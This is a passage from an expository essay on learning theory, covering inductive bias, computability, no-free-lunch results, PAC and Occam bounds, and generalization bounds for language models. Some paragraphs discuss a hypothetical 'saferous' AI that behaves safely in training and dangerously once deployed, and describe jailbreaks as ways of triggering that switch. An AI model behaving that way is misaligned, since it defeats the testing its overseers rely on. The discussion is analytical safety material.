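# What a general learner can infer from finite data: learning theory, computability and priors over programs

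## Learners, data, and why data alone do not settle the next case

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how to draw conclusions about new cases from examples. Its oldest question comes from the philosopher David Hume, who argued in 1748 that observations never logically entail anything about what has not been observed. For example, the fact that the sun has risen every morning so far does not entail that it will rise tomorrow. Statisticians and computer scientists have since made the question precise. They ask how many examples a learner needs before its performance on them is a good guide to its performance on new cases, and which patterns a computer program can find at all. Part of the answer comes from computability theory, which began in the 1930s with Alan Turing and others. Another part comes from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 proposal to treat every computer program as a possible explanation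 of the data and give shorter programs more weight. Learning theory matters for present-day AI because developers train general-purpose systems on one body of data and then deploy them on tasks that the data did not cover.

### Learners, hypotheses and bias

A *learner* is a rule that turns the data seen so far into a prediction, a hypothesis or an action. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of a shopper choosing mangoes at a market stall. The shopper has scored each mango already eaten for colour, from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and for softness, from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy), and has noted whether it was good. Each mango is a point in a square, and a hypothesis is a region of the square where mangoes are predicted to be good. The *hypothesis class* is the set of hypotheses the learner considers, for instance all regions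 on one side of a straight line.

Infinitely many regions fit any finite number of eaten mangoes perfectly but disagree about the mangoes still on the stall. A learner therefore needs something besides fit to choose among them. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one explanation over another that fits equally well. Its two forms are restriction bias, as in a learner that considers only straight lines, and preference bias, as in one that considers every region but picks the one with the smoothest border among those that fit.

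A Bayesian learner expresses its bias as a numerical weight on each hypothesis, set before it sees any data (the *prior*). As data arrive, it uses Bayes's rule to revise these weights (the *posterior*). It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the new data, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.

A source emits one binary digit at a time, and we have two hypotheses about it. Under A, the source always emits 1. Under B, a fair coin toss determines each digit. Both hypotheses start with weight 1/2. Suppose the source emits 1, 1, 1.

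| Digits so far | Weight of A | Probability the learner gives to a 1 next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 1 1 | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| 1 1 1 | 8/9 | 17/18 |

In the last row, A assigned the three digits probability 1 and B assigned them 1/8, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/16 before rescaling, and 8/9 and 1/9 after. The prediction for the fourth digit is the weighted average of the two hypotheses' predictions: 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18.

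Learners can be compared by their *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a learner gave to what then happened, measured in bits when the base is 2. The loss is zero if the learner gave the outcome probability 1, one bit if it gave 1/2, and infinite if it gave 0. Over the three digits, the learner above loses log₂(4/3) + log₂(6/5) + log₂(10/9), or about 0.83 bits, while A loses nothing and B loses 3 bits. *Regret* is a learner's total loss minus that of a stated rival, so the learner's regret against A is about 0.83 bits. If the fourth digit is 0, A's weight falls permanently to zero and the learner's total loss rises to 5 bits. B's total is then 4 bits, so the learner's regret against B is one bit.

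The learner's probability for any sequence is a weighted sum of the hypotheses' probabilities, so it is at least w times the probability given by any one hypothesis with prior weight w. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's regret against that hypothesis is at most −log₂ w bits on every sequence, however long. With two hypotheses of weight 1/2, the bound is one bit. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves the bound for any countable collection of predictors.

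But the guarantee covers only rivals inside the class. If the same learner receives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the first 0 eliminates A. The learner then assigns all its probability to B and loses one bit on every later digit, while a rival that predicts alternation loses nothing. The problem is not *realizable*, meaning that the true source is not among the learner's hypotheses, so more data of the same kind will not help.

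### Programs that never finish

An obvious remedy is to use a bigger class, and the biggest that a machine could conceivably handle is the class of all programs. To understand what that would involve, we need to know what programs cannot do.

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a program. It has an unlimited tape divided into cells, a head that rests on one cell, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head. That symbol and the machine's internal state determine which symbol it writes, whether the head moves one cell left or right, and which state it enters next. The machine stops if it reaches a designated halting state. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly everyone in the field accepts, any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules can also be done by some Turing machine. A single *universal* machine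 can imitate all the others by reading their tables as data.

Some programs never halt because they repeat the same steps in an endless loop, but others run forever without repeating. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, describe a program that searches for twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13) and prints one more digit for each pair it finds. If the pairs run out, the program will print nothing more but keep testing larger numbers forever, never returning to an earlier state. When Hamkins and Nenu wrote, no one knew whether the pairs run out. So deciding whether a program will print anything more can be as hard as a problem in number theory.

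No program can decide in general whether programs halt. Suppose there were a program H that takes any program p and any input x, always finishes, and answers correctly whether p halts on x. We could then build a program q that, on input p, runs H on the pair (p, p). If H answers "halts", q enters an endless loop, and if H answers "does not halt", q stops at once. When q is given its own text as input, it halts exactly when it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. This proof is a *diagonal argument*, which defeats every candidate by building a case on which that candidate must fail. Textbooks usually credit it to Turing's 1936 paper, but as Hamkins and Nenu show, that paper contains neither the halting problem nor this proof. Turing meant his machines to run forever, and he proved, among other things, that it is undecidable whether a machine will ever print a given symbol.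 Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the phrase "halting problem" in 1958.

Halting is not wholly out of reach, however. Anyone can run a program and wait. If it halts, the matter is settled, and if it has not halted yet, nothing follows. That asymmetry leads to three grades of computability:

- A quantity is *computable* if some program always finishes with the right answer (for a real number, to any precision requested).
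- It is *lower semicomputable* if some program produces estimates that only ever rise towards the true value. Let h(p) be 1 if p halts and 0 if it does not. Start with the estimate 0, run p, and change the estimate to 1 if p stops.
- It is *limit-computable* if some program's guesses converge to the right answer, though nobody can tell when they have. The quantity 1 − h(p) is an example. The guess starts at 1 and may drop to 0. No program can approach it from below, since running such a program alongside the one for h would decide halting.

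When a Bayesian learner's hypotheses are programs, the prior probabilities it assigns to strings are lower semicomputable, but its predictions are in general only limit-computable. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) explain why in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Consider a program that uses coin tosses, and the probability that its output begins with a certain string. One can simulate the program on all possible tosses in parallel and add 2⁻ⁿ to the estimate whenever a branch that has used n tosses produces the string. The estimates only rise, so the probability is lower semicomputable. A posterior prediction, however, is one such probability divided by another. If the estimate of the numerator stays at 0.2 while the estimate of the denominator rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and it may rise again later.

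Also, no computable function of a program's length bounds how long a halting program can run. If one did, running each program for that long would decide whether it halts, which no algorithm can do for all programs. Even very small machines can run for a long time before halting. Ebtekar and colleagues report that the longest-running five-state Turing machine that halts does so after 47,176,870 steps. The longest-running six-state machine that halts takes more steps than a tower of exponents 2^2^2^… whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos.

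### Counting the candidates

Suppose a learner has unlimited time and makes no assumptions. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which a learner is served oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time, from the mornings before, whether it will be tasty. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 possible learners, since a learner must fix a guess for each of the seven records it could face (the empty one, two of length one, four of length two). For any learner and any pattern of right and wrong guesses, exactly one history produces that pattern, because each guess is fixed by the record so far and the pattern determines whether the outcome matches it. Every learner is therefore perfect on one history, wrong once on three, wrong twice on three, and wrong every time on one. A learner that expects tomorrow to be like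 yesterday has the same tally as one that expects the opposite.

This is a *no-free-lunch* result, a name that goes back to theorems David Wolpert published in the 1990s. Ebtekar and colleagues give a version that needs only counting. Suppose the target is a function from n inputs to k possible outputs, and the learner has seen its value at m inputs. Each of the other n − m inputs may still take any of k values, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. For any unseen input and any of the k values, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions give that value, because the other n − m − 1 unseen inputs remain free.

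In their example, a function f maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. The learner has seen f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0). There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit these data, about 288 quintillion, and exactly 19¹⁵ of them give each possible value of f(0).

Most people will still answer 0, thinking of the function f₁(x) = x. But f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic modulo 19 (divide by 19 and keep the remainder), fits equally well. The product is 0 at the three observed points, and f₂(0) = 9.

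Choosing a small class of functions is not enough to rule out f₂. It is a cubic polynomial, and there are 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. Of these, 19 fit the three observations, one for each multiple of the product term, and each gives a different value of f(0), from 0 to 18. A learner that allows all cubics can therefore infer no more about f(0) than one that allows every function. There are only 361 straight lines a₁x + a₀, and just one of them fits. But the class of functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ also has 361 members, and the only one that fits is f₂. A hypothesis from a small class that fits many examples will probably go on fitting, but these two classes are equally small and their fitting members give different values of f(0). Someone could object that the second class was rigged to contain f₂. It was, but the objection relies on a sense of what looks rigged, which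 the three data points did not supply. Preferring low polynomial degree does not work as a general rule either, because it would do badly on the function that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten, which most people would also call simple.

The same ambiguity arises with words. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made it famous with an invented colour term, "grue", which applies to green things up to some date and to blue things afterwards. Every emerald examined before that date supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". Ebtekar and colleagues apply the idea to AI by calling a response "saferous" if it is safe while a condition E holds and dangerous otherwise, where E is any condition that holds throughout an AI system's training and fails once the system is in use. Every training example of a safe response is also an example of a saferous one. They add that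 most jailbreaks, the prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, can be read as ways of introducing such an E.

The learner could try to be neutral by spreading its prior evenly over all 19¹⁹ functions. After three observations, the posterior is even over the 19¹⁶ functions that fit them, and the probability of each value of f(0) is 19¹⁵/19¹⁶ = 1/19, the same as before the data came in. The learner has memorised three values but learned nothing about the other inputs, so it incurs a loss of log₂ 19, about 4.25 bits, at every new input until it has seen the whole function.

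Testing hypotheses does not solve this problem. Suppose a statistician draws functions at random from those that fit the data and checks each on two held-out inputs. Each draw passes with probability 1/361, so one will typically pass after a few hundred draws, but its chance of being right at any remaining input is still 1/19. Experiments work for scientists because scientists do not draw their hypotheses at random from everything that fits.

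### Learning the bias from earlier problems

The natural reply is that people have seen many functions before, most of them like f₁. Could a learner learn its bias from experience?

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies to a series of problems. Suppose a learner faces N problems, each with its own function from n inputs to k outputs, and learns the whole function after each problem. There are kⁿ possible functions. If we number them, the series is itself a single function, from each position in the series to the number of the function found there. After m problems, k^((N−m)n) series remain possible, and any given function comes next in k^((N−m−1)n) of them. In the case of 19 numbers, even after a learner has solved a thousand problems whose function was always f(x) = x, each of the 19¹⁹ functions comes next in equally many of the remaining series.

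They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population has a fixed function from the 19 numbers to themselves. Each day brings one input, and a creature survives only if its function returns that input unchanged. The first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11. If the initial population is an even mixture of all functions, one creature in 6,859 survives the first three days. The survivors do no better than chance on a new input, so 18 in 19 of them die on the fourth day. If instead 1 per cent of the initial population has the function f(x) = x and the rest is an even mixture as before, that 1 per cent makes up nearly 99 per cent of the survivors after three days, and nearly 99 per cent of the survivors live through the fourth day. Both runs have the same data, so the difference in survival comes entirely from the initial population.

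Experience can therefore sharpen a bias and redirect it, but it cannot supply the first one.

### The objection that real problems are not random

Nobody expects real-world functions to be drawn uniformly at random, and many researchers think this answers the no-free-lunch objection. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes the case in most detail. It measures structure by *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. Nearly all strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, because there are too few short programs. Drawing problems uniformly at random therefore almost always produces problems without patterns.

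Goldblum and colleagues turn this into a no-free-lunch theorem. If n labels are drawn at random from C categories, then with high probability every classifier p has an average log loss of at least log₂ C − K(p)/n bits per label, up to small corrections. Uniform guessing has a loss of log₂ C, so a classifier can beat it only by about its own length spread over the data, which amounts to having the answers written into it. They also used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets. For most of the tabular datasets they tried, and for two standard image collections, the result was far smaller than a plain listing of the labels, even counting the bits needed to store the network and the decoding code. They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems have no direct relevance to building real models. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) had argued similarly in *A Philosophical Treatise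 of Universal Induction* that the world is massively structured and that the theorems' pessimistic conclusion depends on leaving that structure out.

This is a convincing description of the data people work with, even if public datasets are a favourable sample because somebody collected each one expecting its labels to be predictable. It is harder to say what follows for a learner that has to choose. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) denies ever having recommended an even distribution over problems and says he uses it as a device for comparing algorithms. An uneven true distribution does not by itself favour any particular algorithm, since the unevenness might suit a rival, and he proves that algorithms also come out equal when compared across all possible distributions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only moves the disputed assumption from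 problems to distributions over problems, where an even weighting still needs a justification. Weighting the distributions evenly amounts to a strong assumption that past cases carry no information about future ones. They trace this observation back to George Boole, who noted in 1854 that if every ball in a bag is independently as likely to be black as white, the balls already drawn are no guide to the next.

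Sterkenburg and Grünwald have the better argument on that point, and the claim that all learners are equally good should be dropped. A weaker claim holds without assuming any distribution over problems: for every learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it fails and another learner succeeds. In the example of the 19 numbers, whatever value a learner gives for f(0), some function that fits the data has a different value there. If that function is the true one, the learner is wrong, and a learner that always answers with that function is right.

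Goldblum and colleagues do not really try to escape this weaker claim, and it applies to them too. They recommend a bias themselves, a very flexible class of hypotheses with a soft preference for those with short descriptions, and they justify it by the success of such learners on real data. Ebtekar and colleagues accept the finding but ask what the descriptions are short relative to, and why past success should count when the count over earlier problems undercuts exactly that kind of argument. (Their own answer, a prior over programs, guarantees only that no rival within the learner's reach will do much better.) Calling the preferred hypotheses "simple" does not help either. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that theorems connect the simplicity of a whole class to reliable performance on new cases, but no theorem does so for a single hypothesis, where "simple" covers a substantive assumption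 about the problem. So even under this objection, the bias comes from outside the data at hand, from a fact about the world that people know, if they know it, by induction.

### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's own reply to the no-free-lunch theorems does not depend on what the world is like. The theorems treat a learner as a function of the data alone. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that many standard methods also need the user to supply a *model*, which is either a hypothesis class or a prior. Bayes's rule, for example, has no defined output without a prior. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether such a method works in general, but one can ask whether it makes good use of the model it is given, and there are theorems about this. Given enough examples for the size of the class, choosing the hypothesis that makes the fewest errors on them leads to nearly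 the best hypothesis in the class, and the same mathematics shows that choosing the one that makes the most errors leads to nearly the worst.

Wolpert's favourite illustration compares *cross-validation* with anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation, which is routine practice, trains several candidate methods on part of the data and keeps the one that does best on the rest, while anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. Wolpert argues that, over all possible targets, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it (weighting each win by its margin), so nobody has a formal reason to prefer cross-validation without an assumption about how the candidates relate to the problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that cross-validation converges on the best candidate and anti-cross-validation on the worst, whatever the source of the data, provided that old and new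 cases come independently from the same source.

Both claims can be true. In a world of random labels, the best and worst candidates each err on about half of the unseen cases, so it makes no difference which of them a method finds. Cross-validation's guarantee still holds there, but it doesn't help. Wolpert also objects that such guarantees usually count performance on cases already seen and average over data sets that might have come up, whereas the user has one data set and cares about the unseen cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the two ways of counting errors often give nearly the same result in practice. Wolpert grants that hardly any scientist would choose anti-cross-validation, and takes this as a sign that scientists share a prior nobody has managed to write down.

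On the model-relative view, what needs defending is also the assumption behind a particular inference, rather than one principle behind all induction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald follow the philosopher Elliott Sober, who said Hume made a logical error in assuming that all induction depends on a single principle, the uniformity of nature. Every induction needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one. The shopper's assumption that a straight line separates good mangoes from bad ones is local, so other people can criticise it using what they know about fruit, which they could not do with an assumption about the whole universe.

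Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the reply does not supply the model. It guarantees a result near the best in the class, but the best in the class may be poor, as it was for the learner whose class contained only constant digits and fair coins. The user has to justify the class from earlier knowledge, which rests on earlier inductions with their own assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald expect this chain of justification to lead outside machine learning after a step or two and end at Hume's original problem. They also acknowledge that deep neural networks fit this picture badly, because it is hard to separate the method from the model it receives, and therefore hard to say whose assumption one would be defending.

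## What a finite sample can guarantee

The guarantees that Sterkenburg and Grünwald rely on assume that old and new cases are drawn independently from the same fixed probability distribution. The learner does not know this distribution, so the guarantees have to hold for every distribution. Under these assumptions, one can work out how many examples are enough. The standard framework for doing so is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

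The *error* of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a new case. The user chooses ε, the largest acceptable error, and δ, the largest acceptable chance that a misleading sample leaves the learner with an error above ε. A class is PAC learnable if some learner can meet any ε and δ above zero with a finite number of examples, and the same number is enough for every distribution and every target in the class.

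Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why both tolerances are needed, using the example of a child who learns from a picture book which animals are dogs. The child may never see some very rare breed, so we can't expect perfect accuracy. The book could also, by bad luck, show almost nothing but poodles, so even approximate accuracy isn't certain.

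### The bound for a finite class

In a realizable problem with a finite class H, at least one hypothesis in H fits all the data. A learner that picks any hypothesis fitting all m examples can fail only if some hypothesis in H with error above ε also fits them all.

Each new example exposes such a hypothesis with probability greater than ε. Its chance of surviving m independent examples is therefore less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, and the chance that at least one survives is no more than the sum of their separate chances, |H|e^(−εm). (Adding up the chances in this way is called a *union bound*.) Setting the sum to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

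m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For example, let H be all programs of at most 100 bits, and let ε = δ = 0.01. There are 2¹⁰¹ − 1 such programs, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰, so ln |H| is about 70.0, and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6. The bound is 74.6/0.01, or about 7,460 examples. A program with an error of 1 per cent or more has a chance of at most about 4 in 10³³ of fitting that many examples, so the chance that any such program in H fits them is at most about 1 per cent. The calculation does not include the time needed to find a program that fits.

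The number of examples this formula requires depends much more on accuracy than on confidence. Reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million adds only 921 examples, and doubling the size of the hypothesis class adds 69. Reducing ε from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent multiplies the total by ten.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, relates this kind of result to Hume's problem, since a function's behaviour at a few random points probably determines its behaviour at most of the others. This is useful only if the class of possible functions is small. For the class of all 19¹⁹ functions on 19 numbers, the formula gives about 6,050 examples, by which time the learner will have seen nearly every input that comes up with any frequency and could have done as well by memorising the examples.

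### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Infinitely many straight lines cross the mango square, so ln |H| is infinite and the formula gives no finite bound. But many of those lines label the mangoes in the sample identically, and the guarantee depends on how many different labellings of a sample the class can produce.

A class *shatters* a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. Three mangoes that form a triangle on the square can be labelled good or bad in eight ways, and for each, some straight line puts the good ones on one side and the bad ones on the other. Straight lines cannot shatter any set of four mangoes. If the four form a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. Otherwise, one mango lies within the triangle formed by the other three, or between two of them, and no line can separate it from the rest.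 The *VC dimension* of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters, so it is three for straight lines in the plane.

The VC dimension of a class need not follow its number of parameters. Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) gives the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter, α. This class has infinite VC dimension because, for a suitably spaced set of points of any size, one can fit any labelling by making α large enough that the curve oscillates very fast.

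A class of yes-or-no hypotheses is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite (given some mild technical conditions). Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved the core of this theorem in 1971, and *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) credits Anselm Blumer and colleagues with the connection to PAC learning. If the VC dimension is d, the number of labellings the class can produce on m points grows only like mᵈ. On 100 mangoes, for example, straight lines can produce at most 166,751 of the 2¹⁰⁰ labellings. A more careful union bound over labellings can therefore replace the one over hypotheses. If the VC dimension is infinite, the class shatters some set of 2m points for every m. When cases are drawn uniformly from that set, at least half the points are still unseen after m examples. Every labelling of those unseen points remains possible, so the no-free-lunch count applies to them.

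These bounds can be very conservative. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, quote a 1989 bound by Blumer's group that requires about 24,800 examples for a class of VC dimension three with ε = δ = 0.01. That is more than three times the number required for the class of all 100-bit programs, which is far richer. The difference comes from loose estimates in the proof.

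### When no hypothesis fits everything

Real data are noisy, and the true source may lie outside the hypothesis class. *Agnostic* learning therefore does not assume that any hypothesis in the class is perfect. The learner only has to produce a hypothesis that does nearly as well as the best one in the class.

A learner needs many more examples if no hypothesis in the class is assumed to be perfect. For a single fixed hypothesis, Hoeffding's inequality says that the error rate on the sample differs from the true error rate by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2ε²m). A union bound over the class then gives m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(2/δ))/(2ε²). For the 100-bit programs with the same tolerances, that is about 376,500 examples, fifty times as many as in the realizable case. More are needed because one mistake rules out a hypothesis that is supposed to be perfect, whereas telling an error rate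 of 20 per cent from one of 21 per cent requires estimating both.

With a sample of that size, every program's training error is probably within one percentage point of its true error. The program with the lowest training error then has a true error within two points of the best in the class, since its training error may be one point too low and the best program's one point too high. Sterkenburg points out that the training error also shows whether the class contains a good hypothesis, because if it doesn't, even the lowest training error will be high. Sterkenburg also warns against reading δ as the probability, given the observed data, that the chosen hypothesis is bad. δ is a probability over samples, fixed before any data arrive, and drawing a conclusion about one hypothesis from it takes a further step of reasoning.

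The theory therefore controls *overfitting*, which is doing worse on new cases than on old ones, but not *underfitting*, which is doing badly on both. Ebtekar and colleagues say that one can provably prevent either but not both.

### The Occam bound

A user who does not know in advance how long a program will be needed can avoid fixing a limit. In the finite-class proof, every hypothesis had an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ. The shares can just as well be unequal. Give each hypothesis h a weight P(h), chosen before the data arrive, with the weights summing to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of δP(h). The same argument shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits all m examples has an error of at most

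(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

If the hypotheses are programs written so that none is the beginning of another, the weights 2^(−length) sum to at most 1 and can serve as P(h). Then ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 times the program's length in bits. The resulting bound on error is called the *Occam bound*, after Occam's razor, the medieval principle that one should prefer simpler explanations. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a 100-bit program that fits every example has an error of at most 0.74 per cent. The limit rises to 7 per cent for a program of 1,000 bits and 69 per cent for one of 10,000 bits. For one of 20,000 bits it is above 100 per cent and therefore useless.

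The class of all programs has infinite VC dimension, so no single sample size is enough for every target in it. The Occam bound avoids this problem by giving a weaker guarantee for longer hypotheses. When no hypothesis fits the sample perfectly, the corresponding bound is the training error plus a penalty of √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)). A learner that minimises this total accepts a few more mistakes on the sample to get a shorter program.

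### Does the bound justify a preference for simplicity?

Blumer and colleagues published a version of this result in 1987 under the title "Occam's Razor", and textbooks have often presented it as a justification of the principle. Herrmann (2020) disputes this in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*. The proof requires the learner to choose from a limited number of hypotheses, and short programs meet this requirement because there are few of them. Herrmann proves a closely parallel theorem for a learner restricted to equally many of the *most complex* hypotheses. If the original theorem supported Occam's razor, this one would support an "Anti-Occam's Razor".

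The statistician Cosma Shalizi had made the same point with a concrete case in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). The paper numbers all classification rules and keeps only those whose number is m to the power mᵐ, for some prime m up to the sample size. With 1,000 examples there are 168 such rules. The chance that any of them with an error rate of 1 per cent or more fits all the examples is at most 168 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. Yet the last rule's number has so many binary digits that their count is itself nearly 3,000 digits long. These rules could still be called short, since the formula identifies each one in a few symbols, but the guarantee does not depend on this. It would also hold for 168 programs of a million bits each, picked by coin toss before the data arrived, and almost certainly none of those would have a short description.

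Keinath-Esmail and Louis defend the original algorithms on technical grounds. They argue that there may be no "most complex" hypotheses to choose from, since any program can be padded into a longer equivalent. They also reject Herrmann's claim that an Occam algorithm needs an unstated assumption that the class contains hypotheses similar to the target. An Occam algorithm may return a hypothesis somewhat longer than the target, but its length limit is never below the target's length, so the target is always among the candidates. Some other small set of hypotheses isn't guaranteed to contain the target unless it is chosen using prior knowledge of the target. Because length can't be below zero, a learner can also start with the shortest programs and raise the limit until one fits.

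On the main issue, however, they agree with Herrmann. They think the bound gives simplicity practical value but no bearing on truth, and they quote Judea Pearl's 1978 remark that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". Any other discrete quantity with a lowest value could in principle replace length. Even the technical defence is weaker than it looks. Shalizi thinks the Anti-Occam algorithms are well defined once one chooses how to write hypotheses down, and Occam algorithms depend on that choice too. And a target whose shortest description is very long is a candidate only in a formal sense, because the number of examples needed grows with that length.

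Sterkenburg defends a narrower principle, which concerns classes of hypotheses and holds even if the truth is not simple. It follows from the mathematics that anyone who wants these guarantees has to search a small class or decide beforehand which hypotheses will need more evidence. A short program that fits a large sample deserves trust, and so does a long one that fits, if it comes from a short list drawn up in advance. The Occam bound gives no reason to expect that a short program will fit, because that depends on the world.

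### How tight the bounds are for large networks

A bound is *vacuous* if it rules nothing out, such as a limit of 130 per cent on a classifier's error. VC bounds are vacuous for modern neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a well-known 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones. Popular networks still fitted the training data almost perfectly. Any class that can fit random labels this well is too flexible for its training error alone to guarantee anything about new images.

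The Occam bound can do better because it depends on the network that training produced, not on every network it could have produced. The bound is informative if the trained network compresses into few bits relative to the size of its training set. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first informative bounds for language models, which predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word). They trained models of up to about 800 million weights in a specially compressible form and treated each document as one example. But compression reduced the models' quality, and they wrote ungrammatical text.

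Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated tokens rather than documents as data points and obtained a bound for LLaMA2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights that was in practical use. Rounding each weight to two bits gives a model of about 140 billion bits, and the dataset has 1.2 trillion tokens. With these figures, the penalty is about 0.2 times the range of possible losses. Log loss is unbounded, so they mix a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions to make the range finite. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 10 per cent uniform guessing, for instance, the range is about 18 bits and the penalty about 3.6 bits per token, compared with a loss of about 15 bits per token for uniform guessing alone.

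Tokens within a document are not independent, and the method that handles this dependence bounds only the average loss if the next token were drawn afresh after each passage in the dataset. The bound does not cover new passages. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this average loss is still informative, because an estimate of it has a correlation of about 98 per cent with the accuracy of GPT-2 models of different sizes on other tasks. That is good evidence that the average loss measures something relevant, but the correlation is an empirical finding and does not extend the theorem's guarantee.

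More recent bounds are still loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a limit of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing, and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, compared with 17.97. On a geometric average, the first model is therefore guaranteed to give the right token about 1.7 times the probability that uniform guessing would, and the second about 21 times. Both models are very small by current standards. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) derives bounds for a narrower task, training a small classifier on top of a language model to detect hate speech, and finds that they tighten when each training example has less influence on the weights.

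According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026), the best bounds for neural networks remain significantly weaker than estimates from a held-out test set. The test set gives a tighter estimate because only one hypothesis is left to test after training, so ln |H| is zero. With 10,000 fresh examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error at most 1.5 percentage points above the measured error, at 99 per cent confidence, however large the network. A test set is therefore better for measuring a network's performance, and Occam-type bounds are of interest mainly because they might explain that performance. Ebtekar and colleagues consider it still unclear whether they do so for practical networks.

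### Inputs from a different distribution

Every result so far, including the one for test sets, measures error under the distribution from which the examples were drawn. Servedio compares a learner facing a different distribution to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

How much of the guarantee survives depends on how the input distribution changes. If a program has an error of 1 per cent and no input becomes more than ten times as likely as before, its error is at most 10 per cent, since each mistake becomes at most ten times as common. This bound does not cover inputs that never occurred under the old distribution. A program that is always safe and a "saferous" one, which turns dangerous only in use, both have zero error in training, so a learner that returns either one fully meets the PAC standard. More training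 examples or a test set from the same distribution will not distinguish the two programs.

Some training methods change the data distribution during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the data then depend on the model's current behaviour, which violates the assumptions of the standard bounds.

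### A catastrophe within the permitted error

PAC guarantees cover the worst case over distributions and targets, but even if the distribution never changes, they limit only the average error over inputs, and every mistake counts equally. A system with a 1 per cent error rate that makes a million decisions a day may make 10,000 mistakes a day, and the guarantee does not limit how severe they are.

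Suppose one input in 100,000 is of a kind where a mistake would be catastrophic. A sample of 7,460 examples has a 93 per cent chance of containing none of these inputs, so a program that gets all of them wrong and everything else right would probably fit the data perfectly. Its error rate of 0.001 per cent is a thousandth of the 1 per cent the user agreed to accept, but at a million inputs a day it would cause ten catastrophes daily.

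The user could ask for a smaller ε, but bringing the error of a 100-bit program below one in a million takes about 74.6 million labelled examples. If a catastrophe is a million times as bad as an ordinary mistake, ε must also be a million times smaller to keep the expected loss as low as before. Testing a finished system takes fewer examples, but showing at 99 per cent confidence that its rate of catastrophes is below one in a million still takes about 4.6 million trials without one. At a million decisions a day, a rate of one in a million would still mean one catastrophe a day on average.

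Testers can reduce these numbers by searching for dangerous inputs instead of waiting for them to occur, but the guarantee then applies to the distribution of inputs they thought to try.

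## What an algorithm can and cannot learn

The PAC bounds don't count the computation needed to find a program that fits the examples, and some candidate programs never halt. Some classes that seem learnable are not if the learner has to be a program. The oldest work on this question also drops the probability distribution and the fixed sample size, and requires only that the learner eventually get the right answer.

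### Being right without knowing it

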